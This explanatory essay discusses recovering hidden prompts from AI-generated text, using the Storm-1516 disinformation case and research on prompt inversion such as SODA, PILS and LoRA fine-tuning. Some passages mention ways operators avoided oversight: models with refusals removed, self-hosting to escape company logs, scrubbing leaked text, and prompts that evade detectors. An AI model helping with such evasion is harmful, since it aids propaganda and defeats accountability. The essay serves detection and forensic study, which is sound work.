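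Better evidence for Llama comes from outside the articles. Insikt Group reports that Dougan spoke publicly about using an uncensored version of the model. In a television interview, his screen showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running language models on a user's own computer. This evidence would also help an investigator choose a model for regeneration.

### From an instruction to someone's intentions

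Investigators usually want an instruction because they hope to learn what someone was trying to do. To learn that, they have to infer the instruction from the text, then what its author wanted from the model, and then why someone published the result. A recovered instruction can be wrong, though a leaked one removes most of that doubt. Even with an accurate instruction, investigators still have to infer what its author wanted and why the result was published.

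Suppose an investigator knows for certain that someone asked for a report that makes the dockworkers' union look violent while keeping a neutral tone. A propagandist could have written that prompt, but so could a journalism teacher preparing an exercise on bias, a satirist, or an employee of an AI company checking whether the model would refuse. Researchers often write such prompts too. Kirichenko's instruction to avoid the typical features of machine writing was meant to test detectors, but outside the study it would look like an attempt to evade them.

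How the text was used afterwards usually distinguishes these cases. A teacher shows the article to a class, and a satirist normally publishes it where readers will recognise it as satire. The Storm-1516 operators published theirs on sites posing as newspapers, and more than 90 articles contained the same political instruction. Satire and testing are not plausible explanations for that. Most of the evidence of deception comes from how the operators published the articles. The instructions also show that the slant was deliberate, which would be hard to establish from publication alone, since someone who copies biased sources can produce biased articles without intending to.

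The person who types an instruction may be carrying out someone else's plan. In November 2026, hackers published data from Dougan's devices. Hock (2026), in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"*, reports that the data confirm that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Russian think tank with government ties, financed his work. The data also include messages from a man whom earlier media reports identified as a member of the GRU's Unit 29155. In 2022 and 2023, he regularly sent Dougan proof of payments for running the fake websites.

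Lyndell (2026) reports in *Johnny on the spot* that in May 2022 the officer asked Dougan to post links to two channels with stories about supposedly sinister US-backed laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia, and Dougan did so immediately. Yet he made almost no money from his work, and by March 2026 he was raging in private messages about the Russian government's internet censorship. A true believer, a contractor or someone following orders could each have written an instruction to talk about Putin positively. None of the leaked instructions that Icard and colleagues or Insikt Group reproduce mentions the think tank or the GRU, and no recovery method could have extracted those names from the articles.

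Sometimes a program assembles the prompt. Insikt Group found in 2024 that the sites were posting new articles every hour, and concluded that at least part of the process was automatic. Bernhard (2026) reports in *"Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront"* that the hacked data include a simulation of software Dougan developed to spread AI-assisted disinformation articles in bulk. With a system like this, a person can write a template once and have a program apply it to thousands of source articles. The template is good evidence of what that person wanted from the campaign, but much weaker evidence about any single article, which that person may never have read. If another language model writes the prompts, some of their details may not come from a person.

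An investigator can also make the opposite mistake and clear an article because its prompt is harmless. Much of CopyCop's rewritten material exists to make the sites look credible, and their entertainment, lifestyle and technology sections contain little political content. The prompt behind one of those articles could be a simple request to rewrite a story about a new phone, but the article still helps a fake newspaper pass as a real one.

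### When a company already has the prompt

When someone uses a model through a company's servers, the company may keep a copy of the prompt. Recovering the prompt from the text would then seem pointless, because the stored copy is more complete and reliable than any reconstruction.

Companies investigate how people use their models. The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026) covers Anthropic's September report on the misuse of its models. Anthropic found that a Russia-linked hacking group had used Claude in a large espionage campaign against Ukrainian government agencies and drone manufacturers, and said its findings were consistent with public reporting on a group known as Midnight Blizzard. The case involved espionage rather than fabricated news, but a company could similarly investigate a customer who was producing fake articles.

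That is of limited use to a journalist who has only the article. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (Guan, Arosemena et al., 2026) discusses the same idea for images and gives several reasons why company records are not enough. Keeping them raises privacy concerns, investigators need the cooperation of a company that may be in another country, and there are no company records if someone generated the image with open-source software on their own computer. All of these problems apply to text. An investigator also has to know which company to ask, and the company has to find the relevant conversation among those of all its customers. A court may be able to order a company to hand over what it has stored, but that doesn't help if the company has deleted the conversation or never had it.

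The Storm-1516 operators made this kind of switch. In 2024, Insikt Group found signs that they were very likely using OpenAI's models. By 2025, the evidence pointed to Llama models on their own servers, reportedly paid for by the GRU. No AI company has a log of the prompts sent to those servers. The operators may have switched for reasons other than avoiding company records, since Dougan had complained in public that Western models were biased against Russia.

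The operators may have made more mistakes because they ran their own models. Removing a model's refusals can also make it worse at following instructions, and Insikt Group thinks this contributed to the leaks. In one case, the published text included a model's response that the material it had received was unclear, with a request for more information about the format. But the 90 articles with the same leaked instruction date from the period when the operators were probably using OpenAI's models, so careless publishing must explain much of the problem. A more careful operator could use a program to delete such passages before publication, which would leave investigators without leaked text or a company log to examine.

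The operator's own computers may still hold records, as the hack showed, but those need checking too. An anonymous source gave the journalists the data as a reconstructed desktop and said it was incomplete. According to Bernhard, the journalists checked samples, compared them with other data where they could, and had one correspondent confirm having sent Dougan an email that appears in the leak. Few investigators will ever have a source like this, and prompt recovery is most useful to those who don't, especially when the writer used a model on a private machine.

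### Checking whether a model really wrote something

Prompt recovery could also help a developer defend a model against a false accusation. In *Was it Slander?*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2024) imagine a quiz program called TriviaLLM. A user complains publicly that it told their family "Your face is ugly", but doesn't reveal what they typed. The developer can't reproduce the insult. The user may have told the model to say it, the model may have produced it in response to an innocent question, or the user may have made it up.

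A company that hosts the model could look for the conversation in its records. TriviaLLM is a model that people download, so its developer has no records to consult and would have to work backwards from the insult. Skapars and colleagues distinguish two possible goals. Exact inversion means finding the input that the user actually typed. Weak inversion means finding any input that makes the reported output at least as probable as the original input did:

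$$P(y \mid x') \ge P(y \mid x)$$

Here $y$ is the reported output, $x$ is the user's input and $x'$ is the input the developer finds. A developer facing a real complaint doesn't know $x$, so they have to decide how probable the insult must be before they accept that the model could have produced it.

Their example with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, shows how little such an input may reveal about the user. After a direct request for an insult, the probability of "Your face is ugly" rounded to zero. It was about 0.000006 after the sentence "Your face is pretty." and 0.39 after a meaningless string of English fragments and symbols. No ordinary user would type that string, so finding it shows that the model can produce the insult, but not how this user got it.

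The same problem appeared across their experiments. In a test with 30 short exchanges, searches that started from copies of the output achieved weak inversion in 99% of cases on average. Many of the successful inputs still contained most of the output, surrounded by odd text that seemed to make the model repeat it. The researchers never recovered an exact input, even after a 40-hour search.

Neither result settles the TriviaLLM complaint. The user may have invented the story even if the developer finds a strange input that produces the insult, and a search that finds nothing may have missed the right input. Proving that the user lied would require showing that no plausible input leads to the insult, and Skapars and colleagues have no method for that. A natural question that regularly produces the insult would be much more useful because it would give the developer a fault to fix, though it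 would not prove what the user typed.

### Privacy and false accusations

A method that works on propaganda also works on a cover letter, a complaint to a landlord or a message to an employer. People often tell a model more than they want in the finished text. Someone asking for lighter duties at work might explain a diagnosis to the model and ask it to mention only "health reasons". An employer who tried to recover the prompt would be looking for the information the employee had decided to leave out.

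The finished message may contain no trace of the diagnosis, just as the Epstein article contains no trace of the instruction about Macron. That gives the employee some protection, but a recovery method may still produce a diagnosis because including one would make the prompt more plausible. The employer could then act on a wrong guess about someone's health. Company records create a different risk because they contain what the person really wrote. A company that keeps every prompt to catch a few propagandists also keeps everyone else's private explanations.

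A wrongly recovered prompt can be especially damaging when it is used to accuse someone, because it looks like something that person wrote, whereas a detector gives only a score or a label. If a local reporter asked a model only to shorten the port company's press release, a recovery method might still return "Write a news report that makes the dockworkers look violent". An editor who read that could fire the reporter for an instruction the reporter never gave. If the reporter wrote an article without a model and a detector wrongly flagged it, the editor might even take a recovered prompt as confirmation that the detector was right.

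Mikros explains that US federal judges assess expert evidence under the Daubert standard, named after a 1993 case. They consider whether the method can be tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, whether it has standards for its use, and how widely the relevant specialists accept it. The error rate would be a serious problem for a recovered prompt used as evidence, because an investigator would have to show that a rate measured in experiments also applies to a suspicious article from an unknown model, possibly with human edits.

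The wording of a recovered prompt can't help identify the person who typed the original. Forensic linguists sometimes connect a text to a suspect through habits of expression. Mikros gives the example of the Unabomber's manifesto, which shared twelve such expressions with Ted Kaczynski's other writings, including "at any rate" and "presumably". A leaked instruction could in principle support a similar comparison if it were long enough and a person had written it. But the phrases in a recovered prompt come from the recovery method, so any resemblance to a suspect's writing would be a coincidence.

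## How much of the prompt survives in the text

A text can contain strong evidence about one part of its prompt and almost none about another. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief given evidence, provides a way to measure the difference.

### Weighing two candidate prompts

For a text $y$ and a candidate prompt $x$, the rule is

$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(y \mid x)\,p(x)$$

The probability of a prompt given the text is proportional to the prompt's likelihood times its prior. The likelihood, $p(y \mid x)$, is the probability that the forward model would produce exactly this text in response to the prompt. The prior, $p(x)$, is how probable the prompt was before anyone read the text. A request for a news report has a much higher prior than a random string of symbols, because people often ask for news reports.

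The likelihood of a whole article is the product of hundreds of token probabilities, so it is extremely small. It is easier to add their logarithms:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Log-probabilities computed with natural logarithms are measured in nats. If a token's log-probability is 0.05 nats higher under one prompt than under another, its probability is about 1.05 times as high ($e^{0.05}$).

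Suppose the strike article is 200 tokens long, and an investigator wants to know whether its prompt asked for a violent-looking union or just for a report on the strike. The investigator believes that 5 in 100 such articles come from the slanted instruction and 95 from the neutral one. Running the forward model over the article with each prompt shows that the slanted instruction makes each token 0.05 nats likelier on average. Over 200 tokens that adds up to 10 nats, a likelihood ratio of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives

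$$\frac{5}{95} \times e^{10} \approx 1{,}160$$

The odds are now about 1,160 to 1 in favour of the slanted instruction, but they still depend on the prior. Someone who initially thought only one such article in 10,000 had a slanted prompt would end up at about 2 to 1.

In this example, the investigator can recover the slant but not whether the prompt began with "write" or "compose". Suppose "compose" makes each token 0.0005 nats more likely. Over the whole article that adds up to 0.1 nats, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. If people type "write" ten times as often as "compose", "write" is still the better guess by about 9 to 1, even though the text slightly favours "compose".

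| Length of article | Odds of slanted to neutral | Likelihood ratio of "compose" to "write" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.64 to 1 | 1.03 |
| 100 tokens | 7.8 to 1 | 1.05 |
| 200 tokens | 1,160 to 1 | 1.11 |
| 400 tokens | 26 million to 1 | 1.22 |

The article would have to run to 20,000 tokens before the verb produced a ratio of 22,000.

The 0.05 nats is an average, and a few words may supply much of the evidence. If the article calls the picket line a "mob", and that word has a probability of 3% under the slanted instruction and 0.3% under the neutral one, the word alone contributes 2.3 nats. An editor who changed it to "crowd" would remove nearly a quarter of the evidence.

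The calculation also needs the forward model and a list of candidate prompts, and a published article comes with neither. A different model, or the right one with a different system prompt, would give different likelihoods. Omitting the real prompt from the list is more dangerous because nothing in the result reveals the omission. If the person actually pasted in the port company's press release and asked for a rewrite, the article might still be far more probable under the slanted instruction than under the neutral one. The investigator would then get odds of 1,160 to 1 in favor of the slanted instruction, even though nobody typed it.

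### How much real rewordings change

Experiments with real prompts suggest that wording often matters more than the "compose" example implies. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the log-probability of a response changes when another prompt with the same intent replaces the original. It tested eight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. On open-ended requests, paraphrasing the prompt changed the log-probability by an average of 0.24 to 0.66 nats per token, depending on the model. Even spelling mistakes changed it by at least 0.12.

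These shifts are hundreds of times larger than 0.0005 nats, so that figure fits only a change of wording that barely affects the model's output. They are also larger than the 0.05 nats in the slant example. The effect per token is probably smaller in a long article, where the preceding text increasingly determines what comes next.

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, measured the effect over whole texts. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

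$$d(x \,\|\, x') = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x')\right]$$

Here $x$ is the original prompt, $x'$ is an alternative, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over texts that the model writes from the original. The result is the number of nats by which a typical text favours the original prompt over the alternative. Melamed and colleagues asked GPT-4 to suggest prompts that could have produced a set of texts, then compared its suggestions with the originals:

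| Original prompt | GPT-4's suggestion | Divergence in nats | Equivalent likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Explain the meaning of" a religious saying | "What is the meaning behind" the same saying | 1.2 | 3 |
| "Compare and contrast active listening and regular listening." | "Explain the difference between active listening and regular listening" | 5.1 | 160 |
| "Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI." | A question about "issues that might be caused by the use of AI" | 14.0 | 1.2 million |

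Someone who had the model and both versions of the AI prompt could usually tell which version had produced a text. Recovering the exact wording is harder because there is no list of candidates that includes the original. If a million wordings were equally plausible beforehand, the text's log-likelihood would have to be about 13.8 nats higher under the original than under each of the others for the original to have an even chance against all of them together. For some rewordings, like that of the religious saying, the difference is much smaller. A yes-or-no question about slant needs far less evidence. With prior odds of 5 to 95, about 2.9 nats are enough to make the two answers equally likely.

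### Many prompts for one text

Many prompts can fit the same text, as the definition by Suhail and colleagues allows, and some are prompts that no person would write. Melamed and colleagues generated 100 texts from each of 100 ordinary prompts, then searched for the prompt that made each set of texts most probable. They ignored each prompt's prior probability, so the search could return any string of tokens.

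When the search started from GPT-4's suggestion, it usually ended in a gibberish string, one of the "evil twins" of the paper's title. In 92% of comparisons, the gibberish was closer to the original prompt in its effect than GPT-4's suggestion was. For "Describe the star formation process.", GPT-4 suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3 nats from the original, while a garbled string containing the words "of stars" had a divergence of 4.4 nats.

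The prior rules such strings out. In a further test, Melamed and colleagues penalised prompts to which the model assigned a low probability as English text, which has much the same effect as including $p(x)$. The search then returned prompts that were more readable but matched the originals less well. An investigator should usually accept the poorer match, since someone requesting a fake news story is unlikely to have typed gibberish.

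A prior can also mislead. One based on everyday chatbot requests will assign a very low probability to unusual prompts, such as the ten-instruction template behind the Epstein article. The investigator needs a prior suited to the kind of text being examined, but few propaganda prompts are known, which makes it hard to build one for propaganda.

Near-ties between prompts also appear when researchers can check every possibility. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) scores all prompts up to a given length for small models that predict sequences of zeros and ones. Many prompts scored almost as well as the best one, and allowing longer prompts added more of them. The prompt that looked best on sampled data was mostly the true best when the limit was five symbols, but it moved further from the true best at higher limits. The paper looks for the most effective prompt, but near-ties cause the same trouble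 when trying to recover the original one.

### Why unique hidden states are not enough

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts almost certainly produce different hidden states, which can seem to contradict all this. A hidden state is the long list of numbers a language model computes at each token as it reads a prompt, and the model calculates the logits for the next token from the last of these lists. A function that never gives the same output for two different inputs is called injective.

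The theorem covers standard transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. It assumes that the network's components are smooth in a particular mathematical sense, that training starts from random parameters and that it proceeds by ordinary gradient descent. Then, with probability one,

$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

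where $s$ and $s'$ are prompts, $r$ is the hidden state at the last token, and $\theta_T$ stands for the model's parameters after $T$ steps of training.

Nikolaou and colleagues treat the distance between the two prompts' hidden states as a function of the model's parameters. Because the model's components are smooth, this distance is either zero for every setting of the parameters or zero only on a set that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. They construct one setting that separates the prompts, so the distance can't be zero everywhere. They then show that a training step can't compress a region of parameter space that has volume into that set.

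Their experiments agree with the theorem. They compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike in any of the models they tested. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no matches in Llama 3 and Qwen models, even after the researchers rounded the internal numbers to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced some matches.

A prompt is fairly easy to recover from a model's hidden states. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, tries different first tokens until one reproduces the first state, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. In a test on GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in an average of 28 seconds. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search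 on 10-token prompts to GPT-2. They recovered 66.9% exactly, and 97.5% when they considered more candidate tokens.

A published article contains only the sampled tokens, and sampling discards nearly all the information in each hidden state. Suppose a model picks "close" as the next word with probability 66.5% after one prompt and 66.4% after another. The hidden states differ, as the theorem requires, but both prompts lead to "close" about two times in three. The theorem sets no minimum size for the difference, so it holds even for prompts whose outputs no reader could tell apart.

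Very short outputs can't identify a prompt, even if the program always picks the most probable token. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 127 trillion three-token prompts. The first token of the output can take only 50,257 values, so on average 2.5 billion prompts produce each one. A longer output can vary far more, so it may contain enough information to identify a short prompt, but someone still has to find that prompt among trillions.

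### Searching for the exact input

Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, tested how far such a search can get. Their algorithm, SODA, needs access to the model's parameters. When it has only the text, it looks for an input $x'$ that minimises

$$\Phi_{\text{txt}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[\max_a\, p(a \mid x', y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}) - p(y_i \mid x', y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\right]$$

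Here $y_1, \dots, y_m$ are the tokens of the output and $a$ can be any token in the vocabulary. At each position, the formula subtracts the probability of the token in the text from that of the most probable token. If the text has "port", with a probability of 0.3, and the most probable token is "union", with 0.5, that position adds 0.2 to the total. If the total is zero, always picking the most probable token would produce exactly this text. When SODA has logits, it instead minimises the distance between the probabilities under the candidate input and those under the original.

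There are too many inputs to test one by one, so SODA adjusts a blend of tokens and checks real inputs along the way:

1. It represents each unknown input token as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, with equal weights at the start.
2. It runs the model on the mixture and uses the gradient of the score to shift weight towards tokens that would lower it.
3. It shrinks the variables behind the weights slightly towards zero. Without this step, exact recovery fell from 79.5% to 20.0% in one test.
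4. It takes the token with the most weight at each position and stops if this real input has a score of about zero.
5. Every 50 rounds it clears its record of past gradients, and every 1,500 rounds it starts again from random weights.

Most of the tests used TinyStories-33M, a very small model trained on children's stories. In one of them, the inputs were one to three random tokens and SODA had 1,000 rounds to find them. The percentages are exact recoveries:

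| Information available | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.7% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| One logit per token | 1.6% | 26.1% | 69.0% |
| Ten logits per token | 34.7% | 86.2% | 89.3% |
| All logits | 99.9% | 98.0% | 94.1% |

SODA recovered only about one in six of even these tiny inputs from 100 tokens of text. Adding one logit per token quadrupled the rate. Extra text helped much less, since SODA already recovered 14.8% from 25 tokens.

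The inputs left a trace in the text, even though the recovery rate was low. When SODA had one token of text and found an input with a score of zero, that input was wrong 98% of the time, because many inputs lead to the same token. The error rate was 49% with 10 tokens and zero with 50 or more. For these short inputs, 50 tokens were apparently enough to identify the original, but SODA usually failed to find it in time. A better search might recover more inputs from the same text.

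That holds only if the model always chose its most probable token. Skapars and colleagues assume this in their text-only tests but acknowledge that it is uncommon in deployed systems. With ordinary sampling, even the original prompt would score above zero wherever the model chose a less likely token, so the score would not clearly show when SODA had found the right input.

Longer inputs are much harder to find. In the next test, SODA had all the logits for one output token and up to 100,000 rounds:

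| Input length | TinyStories, 33 million parameters | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | Qwen 2.5, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 3 tokens | 100.0% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| 5 tokens | 98.5% | 92.2% | 42.4% |
| 7 tokens | 86.7% | 32.9% | 2.9% |
| 10 tokens | 13.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Parameter count alone doesn't explain why some models are harder to invert than others. A GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters was about as hard to invert as one with 1.5 billion, while a Qwen model with 500 million was harder than either. Qwen's vocabulary is three times as large as GPT-2's, which gives SODA more candidates at every position.

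Across all ten lengths on TinyStories, SODA recovered 79.5% of inputs from the logits of one token and 3.6% from 25 tokens of text.

Ordinary language is easier to recover than random tokens. With logits, exact recovery rose to 87.6% for the openings of Reddit comments and 95.7% for children's stories, the kind of text on which the model had trained. By running 100 searches from different starting points, Skapars and colleagues recovered some natural inputs of up to 17 tokens. But in a set of 15- to 24-token inputs containing invented personal details, they recovered none exactly. The example prompt for the strike article has 22 words, which is probably more than 22 tokens. SODA also has to know the input's length in advance, so an investigator would have to repeat the search for every plausible length.

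### What the logits add

An experiment by Morris and colleagues helps explain why logits are so much more informative than text. They replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym, then compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after. Further from the changed word, the overall difference between the two sets of probabilities could shrink almost to nothing, because the most likely tokens dominate that measure. The exact probabilities still differed, and much of the remaining difference was in very unlikely tokens.

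Sampling almost never picks low-probability tokens, so when the prompt's wording affects only their probabilities, the effect rarely reaches the text. A slanted instruction can show in the text because it changes the probabilities of words the model is quite likely to use.

Morris and colleagues trained the first model to recover prompts from a language model's output probabilities. Given the probabilities for the first token after the prompt, it recovered 23% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly, and 27% for the base version of Llama 2. A similar model given only text sampled from the language model recovered none exactly.

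The gap was much smaller on token F1, which combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens recovered. The score was 76 out of 100 with probabilities and 65 with text. Much of a prompt's vocabulary could therefore be recovered from the text even when its exact wording could not. Names were hard to recover even with probabilities. The inverse model turned a question about the Charles "Chick" Evans Memorial Scholarship into one about a "Charles E. Chen Scholarship Program".

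Someone who can query a running application may be able to obtain probabilities that it doesn't display. Some services let users add a bonus to a chosen token's logit. Morris and colleagues calculated the missing probabilities by finding the smallest bonus that made the model choose each token. The hidden prompt has to be in place during those queries, so the technique doesn't work when only the finished article is available.

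A later method, PILS, uses the probabilities at many steps of the output. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) made this practical by compressing the probabilities. A model calculates all its logits by multiplying one hidden state by a fixed table of numbers, so the logits contain no more information than the hidden state. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, they estimate that about 4,600 probabilities per step are enough.

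Using 64 steps instead of one raised exact recovery for Llama 2 Chat from 24% to 51%. Some parts of a prompt affect the probabilities only later in the response. In one example, the word "afraid" in the prompt became recoverable only after the model had written "fear".

On the same test, the best earlier method using probabilities recovered 23% of prompts exactly, and a text-only method called output2prompt recovered 21%. However, output2prompt needs about 64 different outputs from the same prompt, according to Suhail and colleagues. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on other data, it recovered about 4% of prompts exactly when given one output per prompt, which is all an investigator with a single article has.

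PILS was less successful with a newer model and with unfamiliar prompts. When trained on 16 steps and tested on 32, it recovered 45% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat but 33% of those to Llama 3 Instruct. Nazir and colleagues suspect that Llama 3's more thorough safety and instruction training makes inversion harder. The best version of PILS exactly recovered only 13% of prompts from a set of conversations unlike its training data, and system prompts were even harder to recover.

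PILS also depends heavily on knowing which model received the prompt. When Nazir and colleagues trained it on Llama 2 and applied it to Mistral, its token F1 was 38, against 61 for output2prompt. They suggest that PILS learns details specific to one model's probabilities, while a method that uses only text has to rely on more general clues. Working from the text therefore has an advantage when an investigator doesn't know which model wrote an article.

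## The first study of recovery for reading intentions

An investigator with a suspicious article usually has neither the model's probabilities nor its parameters. In June 2024, Give and colleagues at the University of Oslo tried to recover prompts from text alone, hoping to learn what people who generate texts intend. They first asked a language model what the prompt had been, then showed it a few examples, and finally trained it on thousands. They call their paper the first investigation of this problem that isn't limited to a fixed set of tasks.

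### Data

The experiment needed texts whose prompts were known, so Give and colleagues took their prompts from Dolly, a public collection of about 15,000 records written by employees of the software company Databricks. Each record has an instruction, a human-written answer, and sometimes a passage of context, according to AIKosh, an Indian government platform for datasets.

Dolly has eight categories, and the researchers dropped three whose answers can be as short as "Yes": classification, information extraction, and closed question answering, where the answer comes from a supplied passage. That left about 9,000 instructions for brainstorming, creative writing, summarization and two kinds of general question. Dropping the hardest cases raises the scores, but this matters little to someone investigating news articles, which are much longer than these answers.

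The researchers replaced the human answers with new ones generated by Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, at a temperature of 0.5. They put about 7,200 pairs of prompt and answer into the training set, and 900 each into a validation set and a test set.

Summarization is an awkward category to keep because a request for a summary normally includes the passage to summarize. The paper doesn't say whether Mistral received those passages. If it did, the instruction the researchers tried to recover was only a small part of the full prompt.

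For the last stage, they added about 3,000 synthetic creative-writing prompts. They asked Mistral for tasks in batches of 20 and gave it five examples, including a news item about the housing shortage in San Francisco and a letter persuading a mother to allow a cat. A temperature of 1.5 made the results more varied. Mistral then carried out the tasks it had generated, and all the resulting pairs of prompts and outputs went into the training set. The test prompts were still all human-written.

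### Asking for the prompt

In zero-shot prompting, a model is given a task without examples. Give and colleagues tried two zero-shot wordings with Mistral. One was a question, "What prompt was used to generate this Text using LLM?" The other was a command, "Predict and return only the prompt which was used to generate the Text." The generated text came after the question or command, and Mistral had to supply the prompt that had produced it.

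They then tried few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples before the new case. They used three examples, each a text from the dataset with its original prompt. The model's parameters don't change, so the examples help only while they are in the prompt.

| Wording | Examples | ROUGE-L | MiniLM similarity | Average hand rating, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | None | 0.18 | 0.54 | 1.9 |
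| Question | Three | 0.37 | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| Command | None | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2.0 |
| Command | Three | 0.42 | 0.79 | 2.5 |

ROUGE-L measures how many words two prompts share in the same order, and MiniLM similarity estimates how close they are in meaning. The researchers also rated 50 predictions by hand for each row, ten from each category. They gave a 4 to a perfect instruction, a 3 to a correct one with minor imperfections, a 2 to a valid one with errors, and a 1 to an irrelevant or invalid one.

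With the question wording, adding three examples doubled the ROUGE-L score but barely changed the hand rating. The examples may mostly have taught Mistral that Dolly prompts are usually short, direct requests. That would raise the word overlap even if Mistral understood the text no better. The command wording includes an instruction to return only the prompt, which may be why it did better without examples.

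The ratings improved more with the command, especially for general questions, where the average rose from 2.3 to 3.1. These averages are rough because each category had only ten predictions. Still, anyone trying this on a real article should use the command and supply examples of the same kind of text. For the strike article, three news stories paired with their prompts would be better examples than three trivia questions.

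### Fine-tuning with LoRA

Fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of one task, which changes its parameters. Changing all 7 billion parameters would take a lot of memory, so Give and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to them.

A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers called weight matrices. Each one turns a list of numbers $a$ into another list $h$. With LoRA, the calculation becomes

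$$h = W_0 a + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A a$$

Here $W_0$ is the original matrix, which stays fixed while training adjusts two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$. $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands them to the size of the output. The number $r$ is called the rank, and $\alpha$ controls the strength of the correction.

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning would adjust 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, $A$ and $B$ together contain $32 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 262{,}144$ numbers, about 1.6% as many. The correction can't represent every possible change to the matrix, but adapting a model to one task rarely requires that.

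Give and colleagues set $r$ to 32 and $\alpha$ to 64, which doubled the correction. They trained 85 million parameters, about 1.2% of the model's total. That large a number suggests that they applied LoRA throughout the network, as recommended in *LoRA Primer*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines. They used the same kind of request as in the zero-shot test and went through the training data three times. Training took 45 minutes on one A100, a graphics processor common in data centres.

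The experiment cost little enough that a newsroom or a small research group could afford it. The paper doesn't report the learning rate, however, which they would need to repeat the experiment exactly. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and Thinking Machines advises one about ten times as high for LoRA as for full fine-tuning.

### Scores

The best zero-shot and three-shot results come from the command wording. All scores are for the human-written test set:

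| Method | ROUGE-L, average | MiniLM, average | ROUGE-L, creative writing | ROUGE-L, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Three-shot | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| LoRA | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| LoRA with synthetic prompts | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Adding three examples produced more than half of the total gain in ROUGE-L and took almost no extra work. In the general questions category, LoRA alone scored 0.50, the same as with three examples. A third measure, BERTScore, stayed between 0.95 and 0.97 at every stage, so it differed little between the worst method and the best.

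Creative writing was the weakest category after fine-tuning, and it is the one closest to fabricated news. A trivia answer often repeats most of its question, while a story or an opinion piece can begin from many different requests. The synthetic prompts were meant to improve results for creative writing, but they raised its ROUGE-L score by 0.03, compared with 0.06 for general questions, even though none of them was written for general questions. The gains may have come from having more training data of any kind. They may also be partly due to chance, since the paper reports no repeated training runs.

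The researchers rated 50 predictions from the final model by hand and gave 60% of them a 3 or a 4. They rated fewer than 5% invalid. They conclude that a model can reach an accuracy of "at least 60%", which is more than 50 ratings can support. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit such a result:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

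Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate of 0.6, $n$ is 50, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is

$$\frac{0.638 \pm 0.141}{1.077} \approx 0.46 \text{ to } 0.72$$

The true share of good predictions could therefore plausibly be from 46% to 72%. The range is much wider for a single category, where six good predictions out of ten would be consistent with a true share from 31% to 83%. There were also too few ratings to tell whether the synthetic prompts helped, since with 50 ratings for each version, even a 15-point difference could easily be due to chance.

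The interval accounts only for chance in which predictions the researchers rated, not for possible generosity in their ratings. They rated their own system's output and didn't report how well different raters agreed.

### "How many months have 28 days?"

The paper prints five predictions from the final model, and the worst is for the question "How many months have 28 days?" Mistral had answered that all twelve months have at least 28 days, that only February has exactly 28 in a normal year, and that the others, such as March and April, have more. The fine-tuned model predicted that the question was "What is the number of days in each month of a normal year?", and the researchers gave this prediction a score of 1.

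They explain that the original question is unclear because the answer also mentions other months. But the opening, "All twelve months have at least 28 days," is a good clue. It would be a strange way to begin a list of month lengths, but it makes sense as an answer to the original question, an old riddle. The recovered question matches most of the facts in the answer but doesn't explain their order.

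The text therefore contained the information needed to avoid this failure. Comparing the two questions with the forward model, as in the calculation for the strike article, would probably have shown that the first sentence strongly favoured the original. Regenerating the text from the recovered question might also have exposed the mistake, because that question invites a list of all twelve months. Give and colleagues didn't try either check.

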